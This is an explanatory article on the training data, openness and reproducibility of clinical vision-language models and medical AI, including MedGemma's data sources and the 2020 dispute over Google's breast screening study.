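# Open and proprietary training data in medical AI, and the reproducibility of clinical vision-language models

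## What does it take to reproduce a clinical vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images paired with text, and can then match the two or write text about a new image. Hospitals produce such pairs every day, because radiologists dictate reports on the scans they read, and both go into the patient's record. Since about 2020, researchers have used these pairs to build clinical VLMs that detect disease on chest X-rays, retrieve similar cases or draft the report itself. Many of the larger models are foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

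The pairs are also patient records, and access to them varies. Anyone can download open data without approval. For credentialed access, researchers must prove their identity, complete training and sign a data use agreement. A hospital or company holds proprietary data, and outsiders can get it only by private contract, if at all. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* that 74% of recent papers on AI for healthcare rely on private datasets or do not share their code. How much an outsider can check depends on which ingredients the developers released. The easiest way to see these ingredients is to follow one image through training.

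### One X-ray and its report

A chest X-ray might come with the report "Mild cardiomegaly. No pleural effusion. Lungs are clear," meaning that the heart is slightly enlarged and there is no fluid around the lungs. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder turns the report into a vector of the same length. Before training, the two vectors are unrelated.

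Contrastive training brings them together. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, introduced the method to medical imaging under the name ConVIRT, and OpenAI's CLIP later applied a simplified version to web photographs. Each training step draws a batch of N image-report pairs. For the i-th image the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

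$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i, u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

Here v_i is the image's vector, u_i the vector of its own report, and u_k the vector of each report in the batch. The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The fraction is the probability that the model would pick the right report out of N. An untrained model choosing among four reports has a probability of about one in four, which gives a loss of log 4, or 1.39. If training raises the similarity with the right report to 0.8 and leaves the other three at 0.2, with τ at 0.1, the probability passes 99% and the loss drops below 0.01. A second loss measures how well the model picks the right image for each report, and the total combines the two. *Efficient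 Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model for Institution-Specific HCC Classification* (2026) still uses this method, weighting the two losses equally and training on CT scans and their reports in batches of 18 pairs.

The report supplies the training signal, so nobody has to label the X-ray by hand. The trained model can then classify a new image without further training ("zero-shot") by comparing it with the phrases "cardiomegaly" and "no cardiomegaly" and choosing the closer match.

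The method has a flaw that matters to anyone trying to reproduce it. Another patient in the batch may also have clear lungs and no effusion, so that patient's report largely fits this X-ray too, but the loss still treats it as a mismatch. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* that if m reports in the batch fit the image equally well, a model that had learned only clinical facts would split its probability evenly among them, and its loss could not fall below log m. To go lower, the model has to use cues that identify the one paired report, such as its phrasing or a marker at the edge of the film.

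They saw this happen on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. Papers usually call it public, although researchers need credentialed access. With 128 pairs per batch, the loss kept falling while zero-shot accuracy peaked and then declined. The model's accuracy at pointing to an enlarged heart fell from 0.394 at the peak to 0.213 at the end of training. With 1,024 pairs per batch, the model learned essentially nothing. Their correction counts a report as a match whenever its statements agree with the image, and it kept training stable up to 2,048 pairs. So two teams could start from the same images, reports and formula and end up with one good model and one poor one because a paper left out the batch size or the stopping point.

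### From matching to writing

A model that writes reports has three parts: an image encoder, a language model and a projection layer between them. *MEDGPT-OSS* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose image encoder comes from CLIP and whose language model is OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 20 billion parameters. Its projection layer, a small two-layer network, converts the encoder's output into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, so the language model handles the X-ray as if it were extra words in front of the text.

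Training proceeds word by word. Given the image and the word "Mild", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss depends on how much of it went to "cardiomegaly". *ICGF-CXRMate* (2026), on a chest X-ray report generator, gives the sum over a whole report as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, P)$$

where y_t is the t-th word (or piece of a word) in the radiologist's report, y_{<t} is everything before it, and P is the projected image. The weakness is that imitating a hospital's habitual phrasing earns as much credit as getting the heart right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, argue that this is why such models often do well on their own hospital's reports and much worse on another's.

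Developers run the training in stages, and each stage consumes different data.

Encoder training can use images without text. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) describes cutting each X-ray into small square patches and training the encoder to generate them in sequence, before matching X-rays with reports. MedGPT-oss skips this stage and starts from CLIP's already trained encoder.

Alignment needs image-text pairs. MedGPT-oss first trains on about 939,000 short pairs with the language model frozen. Most of these are figures and captions from published articles or captioned pathology images. It then trains on about 19 million longer samples, of which 18.5 million come from the accessible part of the MedTrinity dataset and about 170,000 from MIMIC-CXR.

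**Instruction tuning.** The data in this case are about 7 million questions and answers: exam questions, patient dialogues, questions about images, and worked reasoning generated by other language models. The three MedGPT-oss stages took about 335 hours, or two weeks, on eight NVIDIA B200 processors. That is a substantial but manageable expense for a university laboratory.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes reports and a scoring program rewards the better ones, so reproducing this stage requires the scoring code and, again, reference reports to score against. For UniRG-CXR, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft first tuned Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions. The model then wrote sixteen versions of each report and learned from their relative scores. The score was a weighted sum of three measures of agreement with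 the radiologist's report, and a second pass added a reward for making fewer clinical errors. Some rewards need additional data. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards a model for locating anatomical regions correctly, which requires reference locations as well as reports.

### Why the name of a dataset is not enough

MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 imaging studies. ConVIRT uses about 217,000 image-report pairs from it. *PriorRG* (2025) lists 150,957 training reports. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) keeps only the "Impression" section, the radiologist's short summary, and ends with 130,291 pairs. Some of these differences are deliberate, since the projects had different aims. But "trained on MIMIC-CXR" can mean at least three different training sets, and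 anyone trying to reproduce a model needs the filtering code or a list of the studies used to know which one.

Written descriptions of the training can be inadequate in the same way. The text of the MedGPT-oss paper describes training every part of the model in the second stage, but an entry in its list of settings suggests that one component stayed frozen until the third. The training code would show which description is correct.

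Tariq, Lahiri and colleagues (2025), in *Restructuring of Categories and Implementation of Guidelines Essential for VLM Adoption*, blame part of the problem on the standard reporting checklists for medical AI, TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, which suit models trained once on one kind of data. They want VLM papers to report each phase separately, including its objective and any overlap between its data and the data from other phases. Researchers who only prompt an existing model should record its exact version and how they chose the prompts.

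### Reproduction, replication and external validation

Reproduction means obtaining the published result again from the same data and code. Replication means repeating the method on new data to see whether the finding holds. External validation means testing the finished model, unchanged, on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.

Writers on medical AI often use another set of terms. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, ask whether a result holds under technically, statistically or conceptually identical conditions. They call the three kinds "replicability"; Wu and colleagues keep the scheme and call them "reproducibility". The two vocabularies line up fairly well:

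- Technical reproducibility is reproduction: same data, same code, same numbers.
- Statistical reproducibility means that the result survives a new random seed or a fresh sample of similar patients. With fresh patients this is replication. A rerun with a new seed on the old data falls somewhere between reproduction and replication.
- Conceptual reproducibility means that the claim holds in a new setting it was supposed to cover. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) gives the example of patients with the same disorder but different demographics and different hospitals. Replication at another hospital belongs here, and so does external validation, although external validation tests one finished model and says little about whether the training method would work again.

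Reproducing a clinical vision-language model requires everything used to train and test it, whereas external validation requires only a working copy of the model and data from suitable patients. Liu and colleagues trained a version of their system without one of its public datasets, then tested it on that dataset and on 11,815 private studies from facilities across the United States. It beat earlier models on both, which is good evidence that it generalizes, but outsiders can rerun only the test on the public dataset.

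Even with all the original materials, a reproduction will not match the published scores exactly. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only medical language model with 70 billion parameters twice, using the same recipe. It averaged 55.88% on four multiple-choice tests the first time and 55.22% the second, and the two runs differed by 1.5 points on one of the tests. A reproduction that scores within about a point of the original has probably succeeded, and a half-point gain on a single run is weak evidence that a new method is better than an old one.

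Wu and colleagues argue that technical reproducibility has to come first. They think conceptual reproducibility may be neither achievable nor necessary, since a model can be useful for one population without working everywhere, but that nobody can examine such limits properly without the code and data. This seems right about explaining a model's failures but too strong about detecting them. Anyone with the weights can discover that a model fails at a new hospital, but they generally can't discover why, or whether the originally reported figure was correct. Releasing code doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. McDermott and colleagues point out that the code may not run, may omit critical details, or may not generate the published results.

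### Levels of openness

Developers can release the pieces of a model separately, and each piece permits something different.

| Piece released | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Test the model on new patients; adapt it to new tasks |
| Inference code | Run the model as its developers did, with the same image sizes and prompts |
| Training code | See the objective, batch size and stopping rule; repeat the method on other data |
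| List of training datasets | Ask whether a test set overlaps with the training data |
| Preprocessing code | Rebuild the same training set from the raw collection |
| Splits (which patients were for training, which for testing) | Check that no patient appears on both sides |
| Training data | Look for errors and duplicates; with the code and splits, attempt a reproduction |
| Base model's training data | Audit what the model absorbed before its medical training |

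The ConVIRT developers released their model. They trained one encoder on MIMIC-CXR and another on 48,000 pairs of bone images and reports from the Rhode Island Hospital system. An outside researcher with credentials for MIMIC-CXR can retrain the chest encoder, but would need the hospital's cooperation to retrain the bone encoder. Tariq and colleagues note that legal restrictions around patient privacy often prevent the release of models trained on private medical data.

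The Model Openness Framework grades model releases by which components they include. White, Osborne and colleagues proposed it in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) because companies were calling models "open source" after publishing only the weights, often under restrictive licences. The current version, LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), lists 17 components in three cumulative classes. Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, final weights, evaluation results and documentation, and permits use, modification and redistribution. Class II, Open Tooling Model, adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, plus the evaluation data, so that outsiders can check benchmark claims. Class I, Open Science Model, adds the training datasets, preprocessing code and intermediate checkpoints. Even a Class I release is meant to allow only "reproduction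 of a similar model".

A model's openness depends on its licences as much as on what is released. White and colleagues treat openness as all or nothing, so weights released under terms that restrict their use do not reach even Class III. The specification is looser about datasets, which developers must provide but can release under any licence. Developers should also document privacy limits on sharing, and they may link to curated raw datasets online if they supply the preprocessing code. It is not obvious whether linking to a collection that requires credentialed access, such as MIMIC-CXR, satisfies this, and that is the most important case for medical VLMs.

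Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied the framework's ideas to existing medical language models, asking whether each base model was fully open and whether the developers had released the medical data, the data pipeline and the training code. Google's MedGemma-27B, whose weights anyone can download under a licence with restrictions, met none of these four criteria. BioMistral's developers released their medical data, but the underlying Mistral model's training data remains undisclosed. Theimer-Lienhard's team also trained several models of their own on the same medical data with the same public code. The versions built on Apertus, OLMo-2 and EuroLLM, whose makers publish their training data, met all four criteria, but the version built on Google's Gemma 3 did not, because Google has not disclosed what Gemma 3 was trained on.

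The vision-language model MedGPT-oss has public weights and a public training recipe, so an outsider can in principle repeat the medical training stages. But it is built on CLIP and gpt-oss, open-weight models whose training data OpenAI has not released. An outsider therefore cannot reproduce the whole model, or rule out that one of the base models was trained on some of the test material.

### The scores

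Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a pleural effusion. It flags 150, 80 of them correctly. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it does not flag, is 830 out of 900, or 92%. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 53%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 0.64.

F1 depends on how common the disease is. At a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 have an effusion, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an F1 of about 0.29. A drop in F1 at a new hospital therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

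All of these scores depend on the threshold at which the model raises a flag, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A model can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still miss patients because its threshold is too high.

Written reports need other measures. Older ones such as BLEU count matching runs of words, and Liu and colleagues note that they track clinical judgment only weakly. For example, "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. RadGraph F1 uses the RadGraph program to extract the clinical entities in each report and the relations between them, such as an effusion and its location, and measures the overlap between the model's report and the radiologist's. RaTEScore also compares medical entities, but it gives most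 weight to key concepts such as diagnoses and anatomy, and is designed to handle synonyms ("enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly") and negation.

RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore both treat the radiologist's report as correct, so a model loses points for reporting a finding the radiologist missed. They are also weaker evidence of a model's quality when developers train on them. RadGraph F1 was part of the reward for UniRG-CXR, so a high RadGraph F1 from that model partly reflects its training. RaTEScore also improved even though it was not in the reward, which is more convincing.

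## How much published medical AI relies on data that outsiders cannot get?

Most published medical AI depends on something outsiders cannot get, but often that is the code or the trained model rather than the data. The broadest count, 74% from Wu and colleagues, combines private data and missing code.

### A keyword search of 2,610 papers

The survey covered 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning in health (CHIL, ML4H and MLHC) and 2,082 open-access papers from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, all from 2018 to 2024. A program searched the text of each paper and counted it as using public data if the text mentioned a well-known dataset, such as MIMIC, UK Biobank or The Cancer Genome Atlas, or if the website Papers With Code linked the paper to one. It counted a paper as sharing code if the text mentioned GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo or Colab. "Public" data in this survey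 therefore includes datasets that require credentialed access as well as open ones.

By this measure, private data accounted for roughly 65–75% of dataset use in every year. About 60–70% of the conference papers mentioned a public dataset, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. Fewer than 20% of PubMed papers linked to code, and that share barely changed over the period. Conference papers linked to code more often, and their share rose, but at least 58% of recent MLHC papers still had no code link. Conference papers make up a fifth of the sample, so the overall figures mostly reflect journal papers.

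Papers written entirely by industry authors mentioned public datasets more often than academic papers did. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because they classed research hospitals as academic, and hospitals can use their own patient records.

To test the program, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen papers themselves. The program had flagged 10 as using public data, nine of them correctly, but 15 actually did. It had missed six, so its estimate was 33% when the true rate was 50%, probably because its list of famous names leaves out many newer public datasets. For code, the program and the readers both arrived at 23%, but the program had wrongly flagged two papers and missed two others, so its errors cancelled out.

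This weakens the claim that private data dominates. The real share of papers using private data may be closer to half than to two thirds, and with only 30 papers it could plausibly lie anywhere between a third and two thirds. The 74% figure still holds, because it counts papers that either use private data or do not share code. Wu and colleagues report in their appendix that 24% of papers with any citations shared code, so about three quarters would have fallen short even if every paper had used public data. If anything, 74% is slightly low. It may also understate the problem because a GitHub link does not guarantee working code, and the researchers treat their code-sharing figure as an upper bound.

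The survey is weaker evidence about medical imaging than its size suggests. Its PubMed search required AI terms together with "healthcare" or terms for electronic health records, so it missed imaging papers that used neither.

Wu and colleagues also found that papers with both public data and shared code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither, which they present as a reason to share. But sharing may not explain this correlation. Well-resourced groups may be more likely both to share and to be cited, and papers on a popular dataset like MIMIC tend to cite one another. Most papers in the sample had fewer than ten citations, and Wu and colleagues concede that an individual academic may not notice a difference.

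### Models and code in radiology journals

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, instead counted how often an outsider could run the finished model on new patients. Two radiologists examined all 268 AI model development studies published in five leading clinical radiology journals in 2022. For a deep learning model (a large neural network, the family that includes VLMs), they required the trained weights and the code to run them, or the weights alone if the architecture was standard. For a traditional regression model, they required only the formula or its coefficients, which fit in a small table.

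By this standard, 107 of the 268 studies (39.9%) made their model available. Among regression studies, 88 of 120 (73.3%) did so, compared with 13 of 113 deep learning studies (11.5%). The deep learning figure is the relevant one for VLMs. None of the 17 deep learning studies on X-rays and mammograms made a model available.

Retraining was nearly as hard, since only 25 of the 113 deep learning studies (22.1%) provided training code. When Lee and colleagues also required that the software for preparing the images be open source, the number of available deep learning models fell from 13 to 11. They did not test whether any of the code ran. One team had promised its networks on request and replied when contacted, but Lee and colleagues counted its model as unavailable because access required a research agreement with restrictions on use. Counting it as available would raise the share of studies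 with available models from 11.5% to 12.4%.

*Radiology* was the only one of the five journals that required authors to disclose code, and 14 of its 21 deep learning studies (66.7%) did so. None of the five required authors to share the model itself, and only two of the 21 *Radiology* studies (9.5%) did. The rate of model sharing was almost the same in *European Radiology*, which had no code requirement, at 8 of 75 studies (10.7%). This suggests that authors share what a journal requires and little more. The evidence is thin because it rests on 21 *Radiology* papers and includes no comparison with the same journal before the requirement. An earlier survey cited by Lee and colleagues is consistent with this interpretation. It found that 34% of AI studies published between 2017 and 2021 in the journals of the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes *Radiology*, shared code, and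 only 11% shared code that another team could have used to replicate the work.

Lee and colleagues summarize several other surveys, whose results depend heavily on what each one counted. In a review of 83 AI models for head CT, 8% came with open-source code. In a review of 80 deep learning studies from the *Journal of Digital Imaging*, 5% shared code, but 44% either released their data or used data that was already open. A third review, of 194 machine learning studies, found that raw data was accessible for 18%. A team that uses someone else's open dataset has not shared any data of its own, but outsiders can still get the data, so a high figure and a low one can both be right. Lee and colleagues' own survey covers a single year and leaves out engineering journals, where sharing habits may differ.

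A lower figure comes from a session at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, reports that 12% of radiology articles share their primary data, 47% are open access, and 82% of imaging journals have data sharing policies, almost none of them mandatory. The article opens with a talk by Francesco Sardanelli, a professor at the San Raffaele institute in Milan, but does not make clear whether the numbers were his. It names no study behind them, so readers cannot check the sample, the date or the definition of "share". The 12% is plausible next to the 18% above, though it covers all radiology articles, not only those on AI. Without a source, it should not be relied on by itself. Sardanelli opened by saying that well below half of oncology results hold up on retesting. His remark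 that imaging is probably no different was an opinion.

### What Google trained MedGemma on

Counting papers works badly for models that mix public and private data, such as Google's MedGemma. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) mentions MIMIC and contains a GitHub link, so it would pass both of the keyword tests that Wu and colleagues used. But the link leads to a list of which images belong to which test split, and most of the training examples came from collections that outsiders cannot obtain.

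MedGemma is a family of medical models built on Google's general-purpose Gemma 3. The main multimodal version has 4 billion parameters and open weights, subject to the terms of use named in Google's *MedGemma model card*. Google also lists each medical training set and its number of examples, which is more detail than many developers give, so readers can add up the examples.

The table below groups the image data by type. "Obtainable" covers open data and credentialed access. "Restricted" covers everything Google licensed privately or collected itself.

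| Type of image | Obtainable | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Chest and knee X-rays | 232,952 | 0 |
| CT and MRI slices | 0 | 107,601 |
| Radiology question sets (SLAKE, VQA-Rad) | 1,841 | 0 |
| Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | 0 | 199,258 |
| Skin photographs | 2,047 | 51,049 |
| Figures from journal articles | 41,853 | 0 |
| Pathology patches | 0 | 32,550,599 |
| **Total** | **278,693** | **32,908,507** |

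Outsiders can obtain roughly 279,000 of the approximately 33.2 million examples, or 0.8%. Pathology patches, which are small squares cut from scans of tissue slides, make up 98% of the total. Without them, the obtainable share rises to 44%, and 83% of those obtainable examples came from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR.

Neither percentage is a very reliable measure of how closed the model is, partly because the status of some sets is uncertain. The restricted sets include EyePACS, a collection of photographs from screening for diabetic eye disease. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), Google's report on an earlier family of models, lists EyePACS as a private dataset and credits it to the company EyePACS Inc. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists it among the sets that Google licensed or collected internally. This evidence supports the restricted label, but if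 outsiders could get the same images, the obtainable share outside pathology would be 75%, not 44%.

By contrast, some of the data in the pathology row may be public. The model card lists three public collections that have no row of their own in the technical report, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and CAMELYON for pathology and SCIN for skin. Google probably included them in the rows labelled "internal", so 0.8% is a minimum for the public share. If a tenth of the pathology patches came from TCGA and CAMELYON, the overall public share would be about 11%. Google does not break down the pathology row in either document.

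The radiology data in the two documents is also hard to match. The technical report lists 47,622 MRI slices from a set called MRI-US1, but the model card's list of licensed and internal sets describes only a CT collection from a network of US outpatient imaging centres.

### Why the number of examples misleads

Even when each dataset is known to be open or proprietary, what counts as an "example" varies. In the earlier Gemini work, Google's researchers sampled 207,603 pathology patches and produced 1,550,976 image-text pairs, more than seven per patch. A language model wrote five to seven captions for each class of tissue, people reviewed them, and the researchers attached those captions to every patch in the class. The *MedGemma Technical Report* also counts patch-text pairs, and Google says its datasets largely follow the earlier ones, so its 32.55 million pairs may cover far fewer distinct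 patches.

A retinal photograph in the earlier work came with a caption assembled from a short list of labels, such as "microaneurysm is present, hemorrhage is present." In MIMIC-CXR, the report paired with an image differs from one patient to the next and may mention a dozen findings, but a pair from either source still counts as one example.

Filtering also changes the totals. Both projects drew figures and captions from open-access articles in PubMed Central. For the earlier Gemini work, the researchers kept 2.2 million of 15.5 million image-caption pairs. For MedGemma, they kept only single-panel medical images, to improve quality, which left 41,853. If they had used the looser filter for MedGemma, the obtainable share outside pathology would have been 87%, even with no more scans released.

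The raw counts also do not show how much each set influenced training. When Google adapted the image encoder to medicine, medical data had a weight of 2% in the mixture, and the rest was the encoder's original web data. When it retrained the language model to work with the new encoder, medical images had a weight of 10%. Both stages used mostly general-purpose data, including Gemma 3's undisclosed mixture, so an outsider with every medical set in the table still could not rebuild MedGemma.

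The text data is also only partly available. Google used about 198,500 questions from public medical question sets, such as Indian entrance exams and US licensing-style questions, and 200,000 more that a large "teacher" model generated. The same teacher answered the questions, and MedGemma, a smaller model, learned to imitate those answers, a process called distillation. Outsiders can easily get the public questions but not the teacher's answers.

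Counting patients would be better than counting examples, and counting hospitals would be better still, because a training set with many images from few people has little variety. The earlier Gemini work gives patient counts for some datasets, and they vary widely. Its private chest X-ray collection from Illinois had 132,680 images from 12,988 patients, about ten each, while its private CT collection had 753,247 studies from 615,384 patients. Google's table for MedGemma has no patient counts.

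MedGemma depends on closed data more for some abilities than for others. Its chest X-ray training data is surprisingly open. Google reports that MIMIC-CXR was the only chest X-ray dataset used to train MedGemma, and that this was enough to match the best published results on writing reports. The earlier Gemini models had also learned from the Illinois collection. A university group with credentials could work from the same X-rays as MedGemma, but it would have to find its own data for pathology, skin, eyes, CT and MRI. Google also tested the pathology, skin and eye abilities on private images.

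### MedGemma 1.5 closes the chest X-ray data too

Google's next version moved in the other direction. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that can also read whole CT and MRI scans and whole pathology slides. The new training data includes:

- 605,732 chest X-rays with reports from a large hospital system in India
- 282,963 CT studies and 167,674 MRI studies from a US network of outpatient imaging centres
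- 335,825 pathology slides with the written diagnosis for each
- 113,439 examples from two internal skin collections, one of them from Japan

Google added two image sets that outsiders can obtain. The open part of ISIC, a collection of skin images taken with a dermatoscope, has 40,269 examples, and Chest ImaGenome has 39,968. Together they make up about 5% of the 1.59 million new image examples. Even that 5% overstates the new material, because Chest ImaGenome consists of annotations on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which MedGemma had already used.

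The Indian collection is more than two and a half times the size of the MIMIC-CXR training set. If MedGemma 1.5 writes better chest X-ray reports than its predecessor, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is the larger and more varied data, the updated training method or the changed prompts. Repeating the training without the Indian X-rays would help answer this, but only Google can train the version that includes them.

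Google also used the private CT, MRI and pathology collections to train additional teacher models, then trained MedGemma 1.5 on the teachers' output. An outsider would need those teacher models too to reproduce MedGemma 1.5.

The units change again between the two versions, from pathology patches in the first table to whole slides in the second, so their totals cannot be compared directly. MedGemma 1.5 takes in up to 126 patches from each slide, so 335,825 slides could amount to 42 million patches. Google added a very large amount of private data, although the totals of 33.2 million and 1.59 million examples make the addition look small.

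### What other developers disclose

MedGemma is well documented by the standards of the field. Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI, discloses less about Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model trained to interpret mammograms and X-rays of the whole body. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, by Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, says that the company used about 6.5 million studies to build some 18 million practice conversations, but it does not say which hospitals or countries the studies came from. A caption to the diagram of the training process notes that "internal architecture, stage count, and scale are intentionally omitted", and another says the same of the prompts and the models that generated the data. The company describes the report as a release "for transparency and capability preview". It offers the model for research and evaluation, so outsiders can test it on their own images.

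OpenMedQ, a 7-billion-parameter model from Stanford and Ghent, is at the other end. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and Gevaert (2026), in *OpenMedQ*, name all 14 of its training datasets, which hold about 3.35 million samples, including 410,000 that are text only. They call the mix "fully-open", which is slightly too strong because one of the datasets, MIMIC-CXR, requires credentials. At the time of the paper, the weights and the instructions for rebuilding the dataset were due to be released once the paper was accepted for publication. Until then, outsiders have only a public demonstration and the names of the datasets.

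| Model | What the developers disclose about the medical data | Could an outsider obtain it? | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (2025) | Names of public sets, short descriptions of restricted ones, a count for most sets | 44% of image examples outside pathology; about 1% or more overall | Weights, after accepting Google's terms |
| MedGemma 1.5 (2026) | The same, for the added data | About 5% of the added image examples | Weights |
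| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | Totals only | No | The company offers it for research and evaluation |
| OpenMedQ (2026) | Names of all 14 sets | Yes, with credentials for MIMIC-CXR | Public demonstration; weights promised |
| MedGPT-oss (2026) | Names of the main sets, with counts for each training stage | In principle, with credentials for MIMIC-CXR | Weights and training recipe |

A developer who cannot release training data can still describe it. Someone planning to use MedGemma 1.5 in Brazil can learn that its chest X-rays come largely from one Indian hospital system and one Boston hospital, and can test it on local patients with that in mind. A hospital considering Harrison.Rad 1.5 can run the same test but cannot guess in advance where the model is likely to be weak.

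Naming the training data also lets people argue about its quality. Google's researchers removed PathVQA, a public set of questions about pathology images, from MedGemma's training because they and others had found possible problems with it. Gulluk and colleagues trained OpenMedQ on PathVQA, and one of their main results is a record score on its test questions. Anyone can download PathVQA and judge whether it should have been used.

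## What did the dispute over Google's breast screening study settle?

The best-known dispute over closed medical AI began in 2020, before clinical VLMs were common. It concerned a Google model that scored mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer. The model used no text, so its developers had no reports to filter and no language model to adapt. It should therefore have been easier to reproduce than MedGemma or MedGPT-oss.

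### The 2020 result

In January 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (*Nature*) that their system could surpass expert readers. They tested it on two sets of past mammograms that they had not used to develop it. The UK set came from 25,856 women, a random tenth of those screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. The US set came from 3,097 women at one academic hospital and included every woman there who had a biopsy, so cancer was far more common in it than in ordinary screening.

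A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months in the UK or 27 months in the US, long enough to include her next routine screen. The long follow-up is a strength of the study, because with a short one, a cancer that the radiologist overlooked often goes undiagnosed and the radiologist is counted as correct.

The system did best on the US set. Compared with the radiologists' original decisions, its specificity was 5.7 percentage points higher and its sensitivity 9.4 points higher. In a separate test, six US radiologists read 500 of these mammograms, and the system's AUROC was 0.115 higher than their average. A version that Google trained only on UK data also beat the US radiologists, by 3.5 points on specificity and 8.1 on sensitivity.

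The UK result was more modest. Two people read each mammogram there, and a third opinion settles disagreements. The system's specificity was 1.2 percentage points higher than the first reader's, and its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher. The sensitivity gain amounts to about 11 of the 414 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from 3 points worse to 8.5 points better. The system was "noninferior" to the second reader and the final joint decision, but not better than either. Noninferior here means that it was not worse by more than 5 points, a margin fixed in advance.

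### The objection

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues replied in *Nature* in October 2020 with *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They objected that nobody outside Google could check the study's numbers, though they did not argue that the numbers were wrong. Google's paper came without code, and its description of the method left out essential details.

Google had explained that the training code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", and that the written description was detailed enough to "support replication with non-proprietary libraries". The critics went through that description looking for the settings of the system's three networks, and found this:

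| Setting | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
| Schedule (how that size changes over time) | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimizer (the rule that computes each adjustment) | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Missing |
| Momentum (how far past adjustments carry over) | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
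| Batch size | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

Eight of the 18 entries are missing, and some of the others are puzzling. It is hard to see how momentum can be "not applicable" to the case model when its optimizer is unknown. The figure of 120,000 full passes through a large collection of mammograms is implausible and probably counts training steps instead. Anyone rebuilding the system from the text would have had to guess at such details. Google had also left out its settings for data augmentation, the random alterations that developers make to training images, which can change a model's performance considerably.

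The third complaint was about data, since Google had used both datasets under licence. Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that patient data cannot always be public and asked for substitutes. They suggested that Google release the model's predictions with the true labels, so that others could redo the statistics. If the data could not be public, some highly trained independent investigators should be able to see it and verify the analysis. Google could also use artificial examples or a small public dataset to show how its code processed images. Haibe-Kains and colleagues insisted that privacy did not justify withholding code, and wrote that the omissions turned a scientific publication into "promotion of a closed technology".

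### Google's answer, point by point

Seven Google researchers, McKinney among them, answered in a reply that *Nature* printed after the objection.

Google's researchers thanked the critics for pointing out the missing settings and supplied them, including more detail on augmentation, in an addendum to the original paper. This is the only point the exchange clearly settled. Google had called its original description sufficient for replication, and the critics were right that it was not.

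The Google researchers said that most of their work built on software the company had already made public, such as standard image networks and an object detection library. The rest of the code mainly moved data around and coordinated training on Google's internal computers, and they judged it to be of "scant scientific value". Most of it probably wouldn't have run elsewhere, but other researchers could still have read it. Training scripts set the learning rate, batch size and stopping point, and the paper omitted several of these. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had suggested that Google release the code and its documentation even if packaging the internal tools proved too difficult.

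Google had a better case on data sharing than its critics acknowledged. The larger source, a British mammography database called OPTIMAM that Google had helped to fund, was open to any researcher who applied, and another group had already published results from it. The US images belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing de-identified images with one trusted party. The Google researchers argued that releasing them widely would change the balance of risk and benefit for patients.

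That is a good reason not to post the images online. It is a weaker reason to refuse the independent investigators Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed, because an investigator bound by an agreement can also be a trusted party. The hospital would have had to decide, but the Google researchers did not discuss the idea. A researcher with OPTIMAM access could in principle retrain the UK-only version, given a list of the women Google had used, but could not repeat its test on American patients without the hospital's images.

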